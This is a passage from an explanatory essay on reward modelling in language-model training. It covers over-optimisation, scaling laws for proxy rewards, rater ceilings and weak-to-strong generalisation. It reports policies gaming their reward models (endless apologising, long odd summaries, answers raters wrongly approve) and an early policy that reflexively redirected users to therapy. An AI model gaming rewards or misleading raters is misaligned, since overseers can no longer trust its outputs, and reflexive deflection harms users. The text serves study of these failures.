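Crowdworkers compared policies from different stages of training, which gave a more direct check. The policies improved, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because, during training, the policy answered at the end of conversations that other models had produced, while the crowdworkers talked to the tested policies from start to finish. When the researchers used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations, its prediction was closer but still too high. Counting only which answer the reward model scored higher,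 not by how much, made little difference. This suggests that the reward model often ranked the wrong answer higher, rather than only overestimating how much better the right one was.

An earlier version of the project had a clearer problem where training data was scarce. Its policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the harmlessness data, while their helpfulness scores were still in a range that the helpfulness data covered well. Crowdworkers collecting the harmlessness data had chosen the *more* harmful of two answers at each turn, which made the conversations increasingly harmful. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few excellent replies to harmful requests, such as replies that explain the refusal and try to change the person's mind.

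### What fresh comparisons can add

To address this, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons on the improved policy's answers, retrained the reward model on the old and new data, trained a new policy, and repeated the process. They did this roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. Because training narrows a policy's range of answers, they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

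In a controlled test, researchers trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between answers from the original model, a version that showed the highest-scoring of several samples, and the retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data. The fresh comparisons had extended the data to better answers, and the reward model had learned from them.

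The newer comparisons were also harder to learn from. The final reward model matched crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the original model, 70% from the best-of-several version and 67% from the retrained policies. If the reward model were always right and every mismatch were a random crowdworker error, the crowdworkers' error rate would have risen from 26% to 33%. By the rule for close pairs, each of the newest comparisons would carry about half as much information as one of the oldest. The loss could be smaller, because some of the mismatches must be the reward model's errors.

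Even if the process continues until raters can't tell the new outputs apart in quality, fresh comparisons would still help against obvious exploits. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy apologised persistently until training collapsed. A rater who can't rank two excellent answers can still reject one that keeps apologising. The paper proposes a reward model that adapts to the policy's internal states as they change, which could catch such exploits sooner but would not make human judgements of excellent answers more accurate.

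When two outputs are both above the ceiling and free of obvious tricks, fresh labels split evenly between them and train the reward model to give them the same score. This is an improvement if the model had been rewarding length. But if it had extrapolated correctly and scored the better output one point higher, the new labels would pull that lead towards zero. A developer can't tell from the labels alone which has happened. In the misleading range, fresh comparisons are worse than none, because they train the reward model to prefer the worse output and to reward the next policy for producing more like it.

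### When scores rise and judged quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained some policies too far against an early version of their reward model. They varied the penalty for drift from strong to weak and had people compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. With light training, people liked the summaries more. With heavier training, people liked them less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Summaries from one of the overtrained policies were long, poor and full of oddities, though they still conveyed the gist of the post.

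This is known as over-optimisation, and it also happens with simpler measures. The researchers had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one that scored highest. When they scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they used a reward model.

The experiment could reveal the problem because people could see that the overtrained summaries were bad. These summaries fell outside the range of the reward model's training data, but raters could still judge their quality. The table shows what a developer would see in each case if training keeps raising scores.

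| Where the policy's outputs lie | Reward model's score | Raters' verdict | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the anchored range | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Past the edge of the data, with a reward model that extrapolates badly | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Above the raters' ceiling | Rises | Levels off | Could rise or fall |
| In the misleading range | Rises | Rises | Stays flat or falls |

The top and bottom rows look identical without an answer key. Wen and colleagues had one, so they could see that raters approved more wrong answers after training while correctness barely changed.

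### A formula for over-optimisation

Measuring these curves precisely takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

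They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes an output than the original did. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

when they picked the best of *n* samples by proxy score, and

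*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

when they used reinforcement learning. Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table shows the resulting curve with made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

| Samples to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
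| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it successfully predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence as a smaller one's. A penalty for drift did not raise the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like stopping early, although the researchers warn this could depend on their settings.

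Gao and colleagues also explain why random noise alone can't produce the fall in true quality. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then choosing outputs with high proxy scores selects for quality and noise in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, only half of any predicted gain is real, but true quality still rises whenever the proxy score does. They therefore attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike the training data, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality.

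The experiment by Gao and colleagues measures failures at the edge of the data, but not the other two borders, the labeler's ceiling and convincing mistakes. Neither can affect the gold model's labels, which are consistent however good the outputs are and correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation, since in practice labels can differ from what people want.

The omission matters most for their estimate of what fresh labels can do. If a developer divides training into *k* rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

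*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*).

This is the one-round curve stretched by a factor of *k* in both directions, so four rounds would give a peak four times as high. The calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail if there are too many rounds. With human labels, the assumption would fail sooner, because labels on the later, better outputs carry less information.

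### More comparisons, with and without a ceiling

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. A developer should therefore let the policy drift further only as the logarithm of the data grows.

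Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach fitted √ln *M* closely, where *M* is the number of comparisons, and much better than it fitted √*M* or *M*. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Either way, more data brings sharply diminishing returns. Doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises √ln *M* by less than 3%.

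Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. The same rule held, though it fit slightly less well, which agrees with the earlier finding that random flips mostly reduce precision. But the chance of a wrong label depended only on the gap between two outputs, not on how good both were, so this experiment also had no quality level above which the judge became less reliable.

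Their simplified model assumes that output quality is normally distributed and that the policy tries to pick a good output. Suppose we add a ceiling, so that raters can't separate outputs more than two standard deviations above the mean. Unlimited comparisons would then be enough to identify the top 2.3% of outputs, but not to rank them. A random pick from that group is on average 2.37 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.85 for the best of 10,000 outputs without the ceiling. A real reward model could beat 2.37 by extrapolating from what it learned about lower-quality outputs, but the extra gain would come from the model's generalisation rather than from the labels.

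*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation to reward models that can't reliably tell excellent answers from merely great ones. It proposes scoring answers against rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria, developed by contrasting great answers of different kinds. It reports that this substantially reduces over-optimisation. A rubric breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, so it might make it possible to score better answers reliably, but only if whoever writes it can say what makes one great answer better than another.

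*Whether or Where?* (2026) checks how well a reward model's scores are calibrated among the highest-scoring outputs, and uses the result to decide how many samples to choose from. The check requires outputs whose correctness is already known, so it suits mathematics and code but would not help with essays that raters can't tell apart.

### Learning from a weaker judge

Whether a reward model can extrapolate past its labels is a question that researchers can test without waiting for outputs beyond human judgement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human with a small model. They trained it on human comparisons from ChatGPT's training data, had it label new pairs, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model directly on human labels. Their measure of success was

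performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the same large model trained on human ones. If the supervisor matched human verdicts 60% of the time and the ceiling 75%, a student at 61.5% would have recovered 10% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues typically recovered about 10% of the gap in reward modelling, and almost never more than 20%. On standard language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, large student models often recovered half the gap, and adding a training term that reinforced their own answers raised that to nearly 80% in the most extreme pairing. The paper leaves open why reward modelling went so much worse. One possibility is that a large model can already judge fairly well which sentences follow from which, but needs examples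 to learn the tastes of a particular group of raters.

First training the student to predict the text of the answers, without the verdicts, added 10 to 20 percentage points to the share recovered. Then stopping training when the student best matched human labels brought the total to 30–40%. Developers could not use this second step in practice, because it requires correct labels, and if they had those they would not need the weak supervisor. Passing labels up through models of intermediate size helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modelling.

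The students had partly learned to copy their supervisor's mistakes. When student and supervisor differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Students also agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, and in early experiments, students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. For human labels, this suggests that raters' guesses about outputs above the ceiling would do less damage than a shared preference for length or a confident tone, which a model can learn easily.

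These results may overstate how well the method works. A future reward model will have been trained on an enormous amount of text about how people think, so it may imitate human errors much more easily than these students imitated a small model's. The students' pretraining data also included many human-level judgements, whereas nobody has written judgements beyond human ability for a future model to learn from. Finally, Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the resulting reward models, so the models' accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show how accurate they would be once training led a policy to exploit their mistakes.

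The human test labels also limit what the experiment can show. Random mistakes in them would not distort the share recovered, because they shrink both differences in the formula by the same factor, but errors that the raters share would. For example, a student model that no longer shared the raters' preference for long answers would score lower as a result. The experiment can therefore show that a reward model has improved from a small model's judgement towards the human level, but it cannot show that one has surpassed that level.

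*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses the question mathematically, for classification and regression rather than reward modelling. It finds that the student is limited mainly by the supervisor's accuracy, the supervisor's calibration, and how closely the student fits the supervisor's labels. Guessing and shared errors affect calibration differently. If several people judge each pair and are guessing, a reward model can learn from their even split that they couldn't tell which output was better. But raters who share an error agree on the wrong output, so their labels look like a confident judgement.
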